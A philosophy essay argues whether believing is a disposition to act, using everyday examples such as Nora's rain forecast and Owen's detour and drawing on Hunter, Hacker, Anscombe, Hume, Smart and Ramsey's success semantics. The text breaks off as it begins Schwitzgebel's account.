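An assertion is an action, yet people call assertions true or false. Suppose Nora says loudly that it's going to rain this afternoon, and Meera whispers the same thing. They have made two assertions, one loud and one quiet, but the afternoon's weather will make both true or both false, because truth is a property of what they assert, while loudness is a property of Nora's act of asserting it.

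The same seems to go for belief. Hunter, in *The Nature of Believing*, argues that what a person believes can be true or false, but her believing it can't be either. We are tempted to think otherwise because we identify Nora's believing by what she believes. Hunter replies that states don't generally take on the properties of the things by which we identify them. The number 60 is even, but Sarah's weighing 60 kilograms isn't. Jones may own *War and Peace*, an exciting book, without his owning it being exciting.

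Stephen Stich thought that truth belongs both to beliefs and to their objects. In an earlier paper, *The Metaphysics of Responsible Believing*, Hunter quotes Stich's argument that common sense finds only paradox in "John's belief is true, though what he believes is false". J. L. Austin held instead that to have a true belief is to believe something true. Stich's sentence doesn't decide between the two views, because it would be just as paradoxical on Austin's account, where it would mean that what John believes is both true and false. We can still speak of true beliefs if we remember that the content is what is true. We can describe Nora's believing by saying that she is right or wrong in it.

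"Probable" works in a similar way. Suppose there is a 70% chance of rain, but Tom has spent the day in a cellar without hearing the forecast, so there is only a 10% chance that he believes it will rain. The belief that it will rain is then probable in the sense that its content is likely to be true, although Tom is unlikely to hold it. An improbable action, by contrast, is one that someone is unlikely to perform. Hacker denies that a proposition is probable when rain is probable, just as no proposition is lucky when it is lucky that it rained. But he, too, does not take the probability of rain to be the probability that someone believes it will rain.

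### Direction of fit

Something can have a content of this kind without being true or false. Nora's neighbour may believe that it will rain while Nora only wishes that it would. Her wish may not come true, but that wouldn't make it false. Philosophers still explain the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957).

A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. By the end, the two lists may be identical. But suppose the man buys margarine when his list says "butter". The mistake is in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and he deals with it, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, by altering what he has written. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit.

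Beliefs, like the detective's list, ought to match the facts. If the afternoon stays dry, Nora's neighbour, who believed it would rain, was mistaken and ought to give up his belief. Nora, who wanted rain for her garden, is disappointed but not mistaken, and she may go on wishing that it had rained. We call beliefs "true" or "false", but not wishes, because these words describe whether something that ought to match the facts does match them.

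Both the shopper's list and the detective's have to be compared with what the shopper buys. Buying margarine isn't a claim that anything is so, which is why it can be a mistake without being false. Frost (2012) bases an account of intentional action on Anscombe's contrast between mistakes in judgement, like the detective's, and mistakes in performance, like the shopper's.

Direction of fit is a metaphor that explains less than it may seem to. A detective bribed by the shopper may not intend to correct his list when it doesn't match the purchases, but the list is still wrong. So the difference between the detective's list and the shopper's lies in whether the mistake is in the list or in the purchases, not in what people do when they notice a mismatch. To know where the mistake is, one must already know that one list is a record and the other a plan.

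Anscombe herself later defended a kind of truth that belongs to action, an idea she took from Aristotle, in *Practical Truth* (1993). When she signs a contract, she makes it true that she is signing one. A branch that falls and breaks a teapot also makes it true that the teapot is broken, but she thinks it pointless to say so. She uses "practical truth" to mean truth that people bring about by acting on a sound decision, including the truth of the description "doing well". Everyone who acts on a decision believes that he is doing well by it. When he isn't, as when a wicked man successfully carries out a robbery, the result is practical falsehood.

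Some people object that nobody can make anything true, because if someone signs a contract today, it was already true 10,000 years ago that they would. Anscombe replies that by signing now, the signer makes it have been true then. But even if Anscombe is right, the signing makes a description true, such as "I am signing a contract", so "true" is still not a predicate of actions in the way that "prompt" is.

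An action can also mislead people. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, which opens the third book of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume discusses an author, usually identified as William Wollaston, who traced all wrongdoing to a kind of falsehood in what people do. Hume imagines a passer-by who sees him through a window with his neighbour's wife and thinks she is Hume's wife. Hume's behaviour has caused a false belief, but he thinks the behaviour itself could be called false only in an "odd figurative way of speaking". He adds that, on Wollaston's theory, the behaviour would have been innocent if he had closed the shutters, because no one would have been misled.

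### Timing, interruption and success

When she hears the forecast, Nora may promptly conclude that it will rain, but she can't promptly go on believing it until the evening. Being prompt means happening soon after something calls for it. Replying, arriving and reaching a conclusion can all be prompt, but continuing to hold a conclusion can't.

According to Hunter, Ryle ridiculed the idea that a judgement is an event that causes a belief, because we could then sensibly ask how long it took and whether anything interrupted it. Hunter proposes instead that to judge is to cause oneself to believe something, and that a causing takes no time. A jury that "took three hours to conclude" that the defendant was guilty spent those hours deliberating, just as a climber may spend three hours climbing but no time reaching the top. The climber can still reach the top early or late, and a conclusion can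 likewise be prompt even if it has no duration.

A telephone call can interrupt a repair or Nora's thinking about the weather. But as Hacker points out, it can't interrupt her believing that it will rain, or her knowing something. He allows that a belief can be intermittent. Someone may think a friend honest, stop thinking so for a week and then be convinced again. In that case the belief has ended and begun again, whereas an interrupted repair remains unfinished.

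Matthew Boyle nevertheless holds that believing is an activity, though one "in stasis". Koziolek, in *Belief as an Act of Reason*, tests this idea partly by looking at verbs. Someone who was walking to the shop may never have walked there, because he may have turned back. Strolling has no end point to reach, so anyone who was strolling has strolled. Believing resembles neither. Koziolek can't make sense of a man's report that he fried an egg while he "was believing" that it was Friday. The absence of change during belief doesn't fully explain the problem, since a man can be holding a glass of whisky while standing perfectly still. English grammar is limited evidence, and some languages have no separate form for "was believing". But holding and believing also differ in a way that doesn't depend on grammar, since a man who falls asleep in his chair will keep his beliefs even though he will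 probably drop his glass.

Actions can also happen more than once. Hunter notes that we can count how many times Jones took a book off his shelf, but that it is unclear what it would be for Jones to have two believings that the 504 streetcar stops at Garden Avenue. He compares this to asking how many senses of humour Oliver Cromwell had, an example he takes from Anthony Kenny. The adjectives that suit believing tend to describe lasting conditions. Ryle listed "obstinate", "wavering" and "fanatical", among others, and observed that they also suit things like loyalties and habits. Dispositions last too, so it is a further question whether any of these differences show that beliefs aren't dispositions.

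"Effective" means something different when applied to beliefs than when applied to actions. An effective action achieves what the agent was trying to achieve. A patient's belief that a sugar pill contains a painkiller may ease her pain, and could be called effective, but only in the sense that it has useful effects, since she didn't form the belief in order to ease her pain. Philosophers often say, in Bernard Williams's phrase, that belief "aims at truth". If an effective belief were one that achieved that aim, hers would be ineffective, because the pill contains only sugar, but nobody uses the word that way.

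A doctor's diagnosis can be skilful, but the skill is in examining the patient and working out what is wrong. A porter who glances at the chart may come to believe the same thing without any medical skill.

### Why some predicates apply to both

Nora can give a reason for believing that it will rain, such as the forecast, and a reason for taking her umbrella, such as the rain. She can't give her reasons for having a headache or for slipping on the step, although she may know what caused them. "Reasonable", "foolish" and "justified" apply to both beliefs and intentional actions because both can rest on reasons, and these words mostly assess how good the reasons are. Hacker points out that one can believe something wisely or foolishly, depending on one's reasons, but can't wisely have a hunch, because hunches don't rest on reasons.

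Pamela Hieronymi, whom Hunter quotes, describes believing as "an activity done for reasons", though not one that a person can complete. But something can be based on reasons without being an activity. A fear of flooding or an intention to move house may be reasonable or foolish, yet neither is something a person does. Beliefs and actions may therefore share predicates such as "reasonable" and "foolish" without beliefs being a kind of action.

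Hume denies that actions can be reasonable. He holds that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that only something that can agree or disagree with the facts can conform to reason. Actions can't agree or disagree with anything, since they are themselves further facts. They may deserve praise or blame, but people call them unreasonable only "in a figurative and improper way of speaking", when a false judgement accompanies them. In his example, a man sees a fruit from a distance and wrongly thinks it delicious, then chooses an unsuitable way of reaching it. Hume counts two errors of judgement here and insists that there can be no third.

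His argument relies too heavily on truth. Actions can't be true, but that doesn't show that they can't be reasonable, since even a belief can be reasonable without being true. If rain was forecast and the afternoon stayed dry, Nora's belief was false but reasonable. The man in the orchard may have acted reasonably too, if the fruit looked ripe and his ladder looked long enough.

Hume could reply that only the man's judgements were reasonable. But suppose another man knows exactly how the fruit tastes and how to reach it, and misses the last train home to pick it, although he cares much more about getting home. Most people would call this foolish, and they wouldn't mean that he was wrong about the fruit or the train. Hume might say that the man wanted the fruit more at that moment. Even if so, the table still correctly describes how people use the words.

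### Evidence, aims and costs

Reasons for acting usually include an aim. Anscombe shows this by repeatedly asking a man who is writing his name what he is doing it for. He is signing a contract to sell his car, so that bailiffs can't take it towards a fine that he wants to avoid paying because he thinks it unjust. We can ask Nora why she believes that it will rain, but it would be odd to ask what she believes it for, because she needs evidence for her belief rather than a purpose.

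Evidence bears on belief, while aims and drawbacks bear on action, so it can be reasonable to prepare for something without believing that it will happen. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain and Nora thinks getting soaked would be ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella all day. If carrying it is 1 unit of inconvenience, leaving it at home has an expected inconvenience of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units. It is therefore reasonable for her to take the umbrella, even though it would be unreasonable to believe that it will rain. Conversely, someone who counts the kitchen tiles while his dinner burns is acting foolishly, but his belief that there are 312 of them is well founded.

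A belief is hasty if the person formed it on too little evidence, and an action is hasty if the person gave too little thought to aims, risks or alternatives. So "hasty", unlike "prompt", is not a word about time. A firefighter who runs into a building isn't hasty if she has thought about what she is doing, and a hasty belief may last for twenty years. The lack of evidence remains a fault in the belief for as long as the person has nothing better to base it on, which may be why we can call a lasting belief hasty but not prompt.

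"Confused" is less closely connected with reasons. A confused belief has unclear or incoherent content. Many people believe that antibiotics stop working because the patient's body becomes resistant to them, when in fact the bacteria do. They may not know whether someone who has never taken antibiotics could catch a resistant infection, because they have no clear idea of what resistance is. A confused action has an unclear aim or disordered execution. A driver may turn round twice because he can't decide where to go, or may know where he is going but panic and press the wrong pedal.

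A person's beliefs can be confused when her actions aren't. For example, someone with a muddled idea of drug resistance can take her tablets exactly on schedule. When the content of a belief or the aim of an action is unclear, questions about reasons have no clear answer. It is hard to say what would count as evidence for a muddled belief, or why a driver with no clear aim turned round. Pressing the wrong pedal is more like a lack of skill than confusion.

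Bribes illustrate the difference between evidence and benefits. If someone offers Tom £10,000 to carry an umbrella throughout July, the money is an excellent reason to carry one, and he can simply do it. But if someone offers him £10,000 to believe that it will snow in July, the money is not evidence that it will. He couldn't sensibly answer "Why do you believe that it will snow?" with "Because I'll get £10,000". Philosophers call such a benefit the wrong kind of reason for belief.

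It can still be a good reason for doing things that might produce the belief, such as visiting a hypnotist. The visit might then be reasonable even if the resulting belief is quite unreasonable. Tom could also say that he agrees, just as Hunter's Jones can willingly assent to something to please her mother, but that wouldn't mean he believed it.

A belief's benefits can give someone a reason to want it even when the evidence is against it. Suppose that a patient's chance of recovery rises from 10% to 15% if she believes that she will recover. It would be unkind to criticise her for believing this, but the evidence is still that she probably won't recover. Someone who calls her belief reasonable because it helps her is assessing its benefits, while someone who calls it unreasonable is assessing her grounds, so they may disagree only about how to use the word "reasonable".

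### The closed bridge

Owen is driving to a wedding and takes a longer road because he believes that the bridge on his usual route is closed. The details can vary independently:

| | Why he believes it | The bridge is | He turns off | He arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | a council notice that morning | closed | at the first junction | on time |
| Early finish | a council notice that morning | open, as the work finished early | at the first junction | on time |
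| Dream | he dreamt it | closed | at the first junction | on time |
| Missed junctions | a council notice that morning | closed | after missing two junctions | late |
| Traffic jam | a council notice that morning | closed | at the first junction | late |

When the work finishes early, his belief is false but reasonable, and his detour is prompt and effective. When he relies on a dream, his belief is true but unreasonable, and his detour is just as prompt and effective. When he misses two junctions, his belief is true and reasonable, but his detour is neither prompt nor effective, and in the traffic jam it is prompt but ineffective. A belief may be true or false and reasonable or unreasonable, and a detour may be prompt or slow and effective or ineffective. That makes sixteen combinations, and it is easy to think of a story for each.

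Whether the detour is reasonable depends partly on the belief, but also on Owen's aims and the alternatives. If the longer road takes three hours and a ferry crosses beside the bridge every ten minutes, the detour is foolish no matter how good his evidence that the bridge is closed. The case is harder if he believes the bridge is closed because of a dream. Turning off is sensible given that belief, but he had no good reason to hold it. Hume would say that only the judgement is at fault. Others would call the detour foolish too, because they are assessing everything Owen did because of the dream, not just the step from his belief to his action.

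Whether the detour is effective can depend on how we describe it. Anscombe emphasises that an agent can intend one action under several descriptions. Owen could describe what he is doing as turning the wheel, taking the longer road, avoiding a closed bridge or getting to the wedding. If the work finished early, he gets to the wedding on time but doesn't avoid a closed bridge, because the bridge is open. His belief about what he is doing is then partly false, even though he has done what he set out to do.

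## Whether the difference in predicates shows that beliefs are not dispositions

Suppose that it rains, as Nora expected. Her belief was true, but it would be odd to call her readiness to take an umbrella true. This suggests a short argument that believing isn't a disposition to act:

1. Nora's belief that it will rain is true.
2. No disposition to act is true.
3. If x and y are the same thing, then whatever is true of x is true of y.
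4. So Nora's belief is not a disposition to act.

Step 3 is Leibniz's law. In symbols, if x = y, then Fx if and only if Fy, for any property F. If a burglar left size-eleven footprints and the lodger takes size eight, the lodger isn't the burglar. Similarly, if Nora's belief were one of her dispositions, that disposition would be true, which step 2 rules out. The conclusion therefore follows from the first three steps.

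Leibniz's law can mislead when F concerns what people know about a thing. Nora knows that she believes it will rain and may never have thought about her dispositions, but that doesn't show that her belief isn't one of them. J. J. C. Smart's *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), which defends the view that sensations are processes in the brain, gives a useful comparison. Lightning is an electrical discharge, although people could talk about lightning without knowing anything about electricity. The argument about truth may still fail for other reasons, but it doesn't have this fault, because whether Nora's belief is true doesn't depend on what anyone knows about beliefs.

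### Dispositions are not actions

One could make the same argument with "prompt" or "effective" instead of "true". Actions can be prompt and beliefs can't, but this shows only that beliefs aren't actions, not that they aren't dispositions to act. A glass may break suddenly and noisily, though its fragility was neither sudden nor noisy. A solicitor's replies to letters may be prompt, but her disposition to reply promptly isn't itself prompt, and a telephone call that interrupts a reply doesn't interrupt the disposition. So if believing were a disposition, we would still expect "prompt" and "interrupted" not to apply to it.

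Many predicates apply to both beliefs and dispositions. Hacker reports several of Ryle's comparisons. Like habits, beliefs can be inveterate, and people can slip into them and give them up. Beliefs can also be unacknowledged like phobias, contagious like tastes, or the result of a trick, like loyalties. These likenesses make the dispositional view more attractive, but they prove little, because things of different kinds can share a predicate, as beliefs and measles can both be contagious.

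Hacker finds some predicates that apply to beliefs but not to people's dispositions. Someone can believe a piece of gossip for a few moments, but nobody can have a cheerful or timid disposition for a few moments. A person may feel disposed to meet a friend off a particular train, but she can't have a disposition to meet him off that train, because dispositions are general. He is right about dispositions in the everyday sense, but not in the wider sense that dispositionalists use, which includes very brief dispositions.

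### What Nora believes and her believing it

"True" suits the argument better than "prompt", because it seems that neither actions nor dispositions to act can be true. But "Nora's belief" can mean either what she believes or her believing it, and the argument depends on conflating the two.

If the phrase refers throughout to what she believes, the argument is sound but doesn't count against dispositionalism, because it shows only that the content "it will rain" isn't a disposition, and no dispositionalist thought it was. If the phrase refers to her believing, the argument has the conclusion the critic wants, but step 1 is false, at least if Hunter is right that what a person believes can be true while her believing it can't. The argument seems to work only because readers tend to take the phrase one way in step 1 and the other way in step 4.

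Alvarez, in *Reasons and the Ambiguity of 'Belief'* (2008), finds the same slip in discussions of why people act. When someone runs home because it is raining, philosophers often say that her reason is "her belief". This could mean either that it is raining or that she believes it is, so it doesn't settle which of the two is her reason.

Smart used a similar distinction to defend his view of sensations. If you stare at a bright light and look away, you may have a yellowish-orange after-image, but a surgeon who looked into your brain would find nothing yellowish-orange there. Smart answered that he was identifying the experience of having the after-image with a brain process, not the after-image itself, and that the experience isn't yellowish-orange either. A dispositionalist can likewise say that his claim is about believing, which isn't true or false.

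There may be something between the content and the believing. In 1912 the Polish philosopher Kazimierz Twardowski distinguished actions from their products, such as judging from the judgement that results. More recently, the philosopher and linguist Friederike Moltmann has developed several tests for telling them apart. For example, part of a claim is part of what the speaker claimed, while part of the act of claiming might be its first two seconds. Believing isn't an action, but this test gives a similar result for it. If part of Nora's belief about the bus timetable is wrong, that part might be what she believes about the Sunday service, rather than a period during which she believed it.

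On this approach, a judgement belongs to the person who made it, unlike a proposition, and it can be true, unlike the act of judging. Perhaps Nora's belief is also something that belongs to her and can be true or false. *Was Sally's reason for running from the bear that she thought it was chasing her?* takes a more sceptical view, describing Sally's belief as a hybrid, roughly "what Sally believes being believed by Sally". We can call it true because of what she believes, and we can use it to explain her running because she believes it. But nothing settles whether she and a companion who believes the same thing have one belief or two, or whether she has the same belief again if she stops believing it and later resumes. According to the paper, to say that Sally has this belief is just to say that she believes a bear is chasing her.

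Even if such hybrids exist, the argument shows only that they are not dispositions. A dispositionalist can accept this and still hold that believing is a disposition. The philosopher Alan White seems to have combined ideas of this kind. Hacker cites him both for arguing against treating what we believe as a proposition and for explaining believing as a disposition to behave as if p, where behaving includes reacting and thinking.

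A critic could reply that we can call Nora's believing true, meaning only that its content is true. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but step 2 then means that no disposition to act has a true content. The critic would have to show this, and it isn't enough to point out that "her disposition is true" sounds wrong.

### Odd sentences and identity

A sentence that sounds wrong may not tell us what a thing is. One objection to Smart's view that experiences are brain processes was that a movement of molecules in the brain can be swift or slow, straight or circular, while it makes no sense to say this of the experience of seeing something yellow. Smart replied that two expressions can refer to the same thing even though people use them differently. We use "somebody" and "the doctor" differently, but if the doctor telephones, the somebody who telephoned is the doctor. He thought that "a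 swift experience" has no meaning yet, but that people could easily adopt a convention that gave it one.

Category mistakes often depend on narrow facts about vocabulary. Ofra Magidor points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Category Mistakes* that Hebrew has a special verb for picking grapes and another for putting on socks. Using the first of dates or the second of gloves is a category mistake in Hebrew, but English speakers can say that they pick dates and put on gloves. The oddity can also arise when the two things described are identical. In Alvarez's example, Amy's bicycle may be a generous present, even though a bicycle can't be generous.

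Philosophers and linguists also dispute what is wrong with category mistakes, and what follows from one depends on the answer. Ryle, who coined the term, thought that category mistakes are meaningless and that they show which things belong to different categories. If so, perhaps "Nora's disposition is true" is meaningless. But denying a category mistake is just as odd, so "Nora's disposition isn't true" would presumably be meaningless too. Step 2 is a general statement of that kind, so it would also be meaningless and couldn't serve as a premise. A critic can say instead that "true" doesn't apply to dispositions, but that is a claim about a word and shows only that we can't swap "belief" and "disposition" in every sentence.

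Some sentences sound wrong because of what people assume. In Magidor's example, "The priest is pregnant" is odd only among people who assume that all priests are men. Perhaps "Nora's disposition is true" is odd because people assume that dispositions have nothing to do with truth. If believing is a disposition, that assumption is mistaken. But the sentence would still sound odd to people who made it, so its oddity can't settle whether believing is a disposition.

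Magidor notes that philosophers have a similar dispute about statues. A statue may be Romanesque, but it sounds wrong to call the lump of clay Romanesque, and some conclude that the statue and the lump are two things. Quine thought that category mistakes have a meaning, and called the view that they have none "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". He had little reason to worry about an argument based on a category mistake when he called belief a bundle of dispositions.

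However, if odd predications never counted against an identity, one could identify anything with anything. Ryle observed that he could be in bed and Saturday couldn't. Nobody would be impressed by the claim that Ryle was identical with Saturday and that we just hadn't yet given a sense to "Saturday is in bed". Smart's proposal is more credible because he could explain what a swift experience would be, namely one in which the relevant brain process is swift. A dispositionalist who wants to use Smart's reply should be able to explain what it would be for a disposition to be true.

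### Being right or wrong

A better argument drops the noun "belief". Hunter thinks the noun encourages us to treat believing as a thing inside the believer, when it is more like being tall. A chair may be tall, become short when someone saws off its legs, and be tall again once it is repaired. It makes no sense to ask whether this is the same tallness it had before. If Nora's believing is a condition of this kind, we should ask what follows from her being in it.

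If she believes that it will rain, it follows that she is right if it will and wrong if it won't. Hacker argues that nothing of the sort generally follows from having a disposition. If we learn that Nora is irritable, we can't ask whether she is right or wrong in being so, except in the sense of whether she ought to be. Hacker credits the argument to Arthur Collins, who developed it at length in *The Nature of Mental Things* (1987). We can set it out like this:

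1. If someone believes that p, she is right if p and wrong if not p.
2. Someone can have any given disposition to act without being right if p and wrong if not p.
3. If believing that p were having a certain disposition to act, nobody could have the disposition without being right if p and wrong if not p.
4. So believing that p is not having a disposition to act.

None of the earlier replies works here. The argument compares believing with having a disposition rather than with acting, and "right" describes Nora, not what she believes. The sentence "Nora is disposed to take an umbrella, so she is right if it rains" is a poor inference but not a category mistake.

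Premise 2 is harder to establish than it looks. To refute the identity claim, the critic needs an example of someone who has the disposition that dispositionalists identify with believing, but who is not right or wrong in the way a believer would be. The fact that "she is disposed to take an umbrella" doesn't mean the same as any statement about being right would count against the translation claim, but not against the identity claim.

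Some phobias show that a person can have quite a strong disposition to act as if p without being wrong when p is false. Karim is terrified of lifts. He climbs eight flights of stairs to his office, and if colleagues push him into the lift, he sweats and holds the rail all the way up. In these respects he behaves as if the lift were about to fall, but he knows that it is safe, so he hasn't made a mistake about anything when it reaches the eighth floor.

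But Karim doesn't behave in every way like a man who believes that the lift will fall. He would let his mother use it, and he would bet a month's salary on its arriving safely. Dispositionalists can say that believing is having the whole collection of dispositions and that he has only some of them. Hacker also claims only that ascribing a disposition doesn't "generally" imply that anyone is right or wrong, so dispositionalists can reply that the dispositions that constitute belief are an exception.

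Hacker accepts that L. J. Cohen's dispositional account would meet the objection. Cohen held that believing that p is a disposition normally to feel it true that p when one considers the matter, whatever one is willing to do or say. Someone who feels it true that it will rain is right if it will and wrong if it won't, and the disposition gets this feature from the feeling. Hacker still rejects the account. He thinks that feeling it true that p is having a hunch that p, which is feeling some inclination to believe it, so Cohen has explained belief in terms of belief. People also believe many things that they don't have hunches about. Someone who has read in the newspaper that a couple have married can't have a strong feeling that they have married, although she might have a strong feeling that they will be happy.

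Cohen might say that he means something other than a hunch, such as the way a statement seems correct to someone when she considers it. But his account does not help anyone who thinks that belief is a disposition to act, because he allows that a believer may be unwilling to act on what she believes.

### "I believe it, but it isn't so"

Hacker also uses Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. It would be absurd for Nora to say, "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't raining," even though the sentence may well be true, since she may be in a windowless office and not know that the rain has stopped. The absurdity arises only when she says it of herself in the present tense. Meera can say without absurdity that Nora believes it is raining when it isn't, and Nora can say the next day that she believed it was raining when it wasn't.

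It isn't absurd to say, "I tend to act as if it were raining, but it isn't raining." The remark needs an explanation, but it's easy to think of some. The speaker may be an actor rehearsing a storm scene. The prudent Russian who praised Stalin in public could have said something similar to a trusted friend. Hacker argues that if believing that p were only a tendency to act as if p, Nora's two sentences should be equally absurd.

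The comparison doesn't refute the identity claim on its own, because two reports of the same thing can differ in what the speaker does by making them. Saying "I promise to come, but I won't" is self-defeating, while saying "I am uttering the words 'I promise to come', but I won't come" is merely strange, even though to utter those words in the right circumstances is to make a promise. Hacker himself describes a use of "I believe" in which speakers announce where they stand on a question. If Nora says "I believe it is raining, but it isn't", she takes a stand and abandons it in the same sentence. People don't use "I tend to act as if" to take a stand, so if she says that instead, she has no stand to abandon. This explains the absurdity by how the words are used, and it fits a dispositional account as well as any other.

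Dispositionalists can also describe the tendency more fully, and most include a readiness to say that it is raining when one is being frank. Suppose that Nora says, "I'd frankly tell anyone who asked that it is raining, and I'd rely on it in everything I do, but it isn't raining." This is nearly as absurd as the original sentence, because by frankly saying that it isn't raining she shows that she lacks the readiness she has just claimed. This readiness also explains why Meera can say the same of Nora without absurdity, since Meera's frankness is no evidence of what Nora is ready to say.

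So Moore's paradox counts against equating belief with a bare tendency to act as if p, but much less against a broader account. The broader account depends on frankness, though, which is roughly saying what one believes. Strict behaviourists can't use frankness to define belief, because the definition would be circular.

### Truth as success

The dispositionalist's best answer to the right-or-wrong argument is to explain how a disposition to act could have a truth condition. Philosophers call the theory that offers this explanation success semantics. It goes back to the symposium that Ramsey and Moore published as *Facts and Propositions* (1927), in the part that Ramsey wrote. His chicken, which has learned to refuse a certain sort of caterpillar, faces four possible outcomes:

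| | If the caterpillars are poisonous | If they are edible |
|---|---|---|
| The chicken refuses them | it avoids an upset stomach | it misses a good dinner |
| The chicken eats them | it gets an upset stomach | it gets a good dinner |

Ramsey was willing to count the chicken's refusal to eat the caterpillars as a belief that they are poisonous, since refusing is useful only if they are. He added that the refusal would be true on the same condition. By the same rule, a chicken that ate them would believe that they were edible. The truth condition comes from the chicken's behaviour and needs, so we don't have to find a sentence or picture inside its head.

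Pragmatists sometimes say that a true belief is one that is useful to have. Critics answer that many false beliefs are useful, as when a patient feels better because she trusts a sugar pill. Ramsey avoids this objection in a footnote. He takes "it is useful to believe that p" to mean that it is useful to do things that are useful if and only if p. Doing those things is useful just when p, so "it is useful to believe that p" is equivalent to p. The patient's trust is useful in a different way, because it relieves her pain directly rather than by leading her to do things that would be useful only if the pill contained a drug.

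Ramsey didn't offer this as an account of human belief in general. He went on to discuss beliefs that people express in words, which he took to consist of words and a feeling of belief. He thought the importance of these beliefs also lay in their causes and effects, but he added that "there is no uniform action which believing 'p' will always produce".

In a 1990 paper, J. T. Whyte extended the idea to human beings by bringing in desires, much as Stalnaker had. As Shojaeenejad puts the basic idea in *Success Semantics*, a state of an agent is a belief that P if it tends to combine with the agent's desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if P. Suppose that Nora is in some state that affects what she does this afternoon. If she wants to stay dry, she takes an umbrella. If she wants to feel rain on her face, she goes for a walk without one. If she wants her garden watered,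 she leaves the hose coiled up. If it rains, she will get what she wants in all three cases. If it doesn't, she will still stay dry, but she won't feel rain on her face and her garden won't be watered. Rain is the condition under which the state leads to success whichever of these things she wants, so the state is a belief that it will rain.

This directly answers the right-or-wrong argument. Nora is right if it rains because the success of her actions, whatever she might desire, depends on rain. A fragile glass can't be right or wrong, because it has no desires and doesn't succeed in anything by breaking. The account also gives "a true disposition" the sense it lacked, namely a disposition whose success condition holds.

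The answer works only if success conditions give beliefs the right contents, and there are good reasons to doubt that they always do. Taking an umbrella will keep Nora dry in the rain only if the umbrella works. So the condition for her success seems to be that it will rain and the umbrella works, and the definition seems to give this whole content to both her belief about the weather and her belief about the umbrella.

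One remedy is to compare the different actions that each belief leads to. Nora's belief about the weather also leads her to leave the hose coiled up, which doesn't involve an umbrella. Her belief about the umbrella might lead her to lend it to a friend as a sunshade. The success of every action based on the first belief depends on the rain, and the success of those based on the second depends on the state of the umbrella. But some conditions affect the success of nearly everything she does. She will fail in all these projects if she faints on the doorstep, and she may never have considered that she might. It would be absurd to make "and I shall not faint" part of what she believes about the weather. A defender can restrict the definition to normal conditions, but then has to explain which conditions are normal without saying that they are the ones in which true beliefs lead to success.

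False beliefs can also lead to success by luck. When Owen wrongly believed that the bridge was closed, his detour still got him to the wedding on time. Or suppose a man believes that his train leaves at 10.00 and that his watch is right. In fact the train leaves at 9.50 and his watch is ten minutes fast. He reaches the platform when his watch shows 9.55. It is really 9.45, so he catches the train because his two mistakes cancel out.

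Owen's case isn't a serious problem for Whyte, because the definition concerns what would happen whatever Owen wanted. If he had wanted an empty road on which to teach his daughter to cycle, he would have gone to the bridge because of the same belief, and found traffic. The man with the fast watch is a harder case. If he keeps relying on the same watch and the same wrong departure time, he will catch that train every morning. To separate his two mistakes, we have to imagine him using one belief without the other, for instance by telling a friend with an accurate watch when the train leaves. To conclude that she would miss the train because of what he told her, and not because of something else she believed, we have to assume that her other beliefs are true. So the truth conditions of any one belief depend on those of many others, and the theory has to settle them all together.

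Pessimistic beliefs raise a different problem for the theory. Suppose Leo wakes up convinced that whatever he attempts today will fail. If he is right, nothing he does because of this belief will succeed. So the belief's truth can't be the condition that would make his actions succeed, yet we understand what he believes.

We also naturally say that Nora kept dry because she was right about the rain. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* contrasts theories on which the truth of beliefs explains success with a theory that explains the truth of a belief by the success of actions. If Nora's belief counts as true because her actions succeed, it seems that its truth can't explain why they do. The problem is less serious than it looks, because Whyte's definition covers what she would do given any desire, while we want to explain one dry afternoon. That she would have succeeded in many other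 projects is at least some explanation of why she succeeded in this one.

Defenders of success semantics have revised it in reply to such objections. González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Still Unsuccessful* that the revisions by Bence Nanay and by Dokic and Engel leave important problems unsolved. One could also apply the theory only to very simple states that lead immediately to action, such as the one that guides a hand towards a cup, and it may well work best there. But it would then leave out beliefs about Stalin or the founding of Rome, which dispositionalists also have to explain.

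### What a disposition must include

Even a perfect version of success semantics wouldn't rescue strict behavioural dispositionalism. Success semantics uses desires and their fulfilment to give beliefs their truth conditions, and it usually has to assume that the agent's other beliefs are true. It also doesn't require believing to be a disposition. In Shojaeenejad's formulation, a state of the agent, such as a neural state, has the content. The dispositions explain why the state has that content, much as a banknote's use in trade explains why it is worth ten pounds, although the banknote is not itself a use.

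The right-or-wrong argument still has force if we describe dispositions only in terms of outward behaviour. Tom leaves his umbrella at home because he expects rain and wants to get wet. Priya leaves hers because she expects a dry afternoon and wants her hands free. If it rains, Tom was right and Priya was wrong, although both were disposed to go out without an umbrella. That disposition can't be what makes Tom right, or it would make Priya right too. If we add further outward dispositions, such as what each would say about the weather, we can always suppose that they also differ in what they want other people to think, so that they would say the same thing. This supports premise 2 for purely outward dispositions, which Karim's fear of lifts alone could not do.

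This version of the argument doesn't depend on whether "true disposition" sounds odd, or on an ambiguity in "belief". It is sound, but it leaves open whether believing is a disposition of some kind. If believing that it will rain includes being disposed to judge that it will, as broad dispositionalists can say, then Tom and Priya have different dispositions, and that difference explains why one of them is right. But broad dispositionalists can give this explanation only by taking for granted that judgements are themselves right or wrong, so they still need an account of what gives a judgement its content.

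## How belief can be tied to conduct without being a disposition to act

People who share a belief may have no outward disposition in common, as Nora and her neighbours show. An account of belief has to allow for this and also explain why beliefs couldn't be entirely unconnected with what people do. At least four kinds of account try to do both. Their implications for Nora's case are mostly the same, so philosophers compare them using stranger cases, such as a professor whose reactions conflict with her sincere opinions, an alien whose insides nobody has examined, and a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table.

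### Patterns of acting, feeling and thinking

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), by Eric Schwitzgebel, is probably the best-known recent defence of broad dispositionalism. People have a rough idea of how someone with a given belief would typically act, feel and think, which Schwitzgebel calls the belief's dispositional stereotype. Someone who fits the stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge will look there if she wants a beer, will feel surprised if she finds none, and will conclude that there is beer in the house. On his account, believing something is just matching its stereotype well enough, and how close the match must be depends partly on why we are asking.

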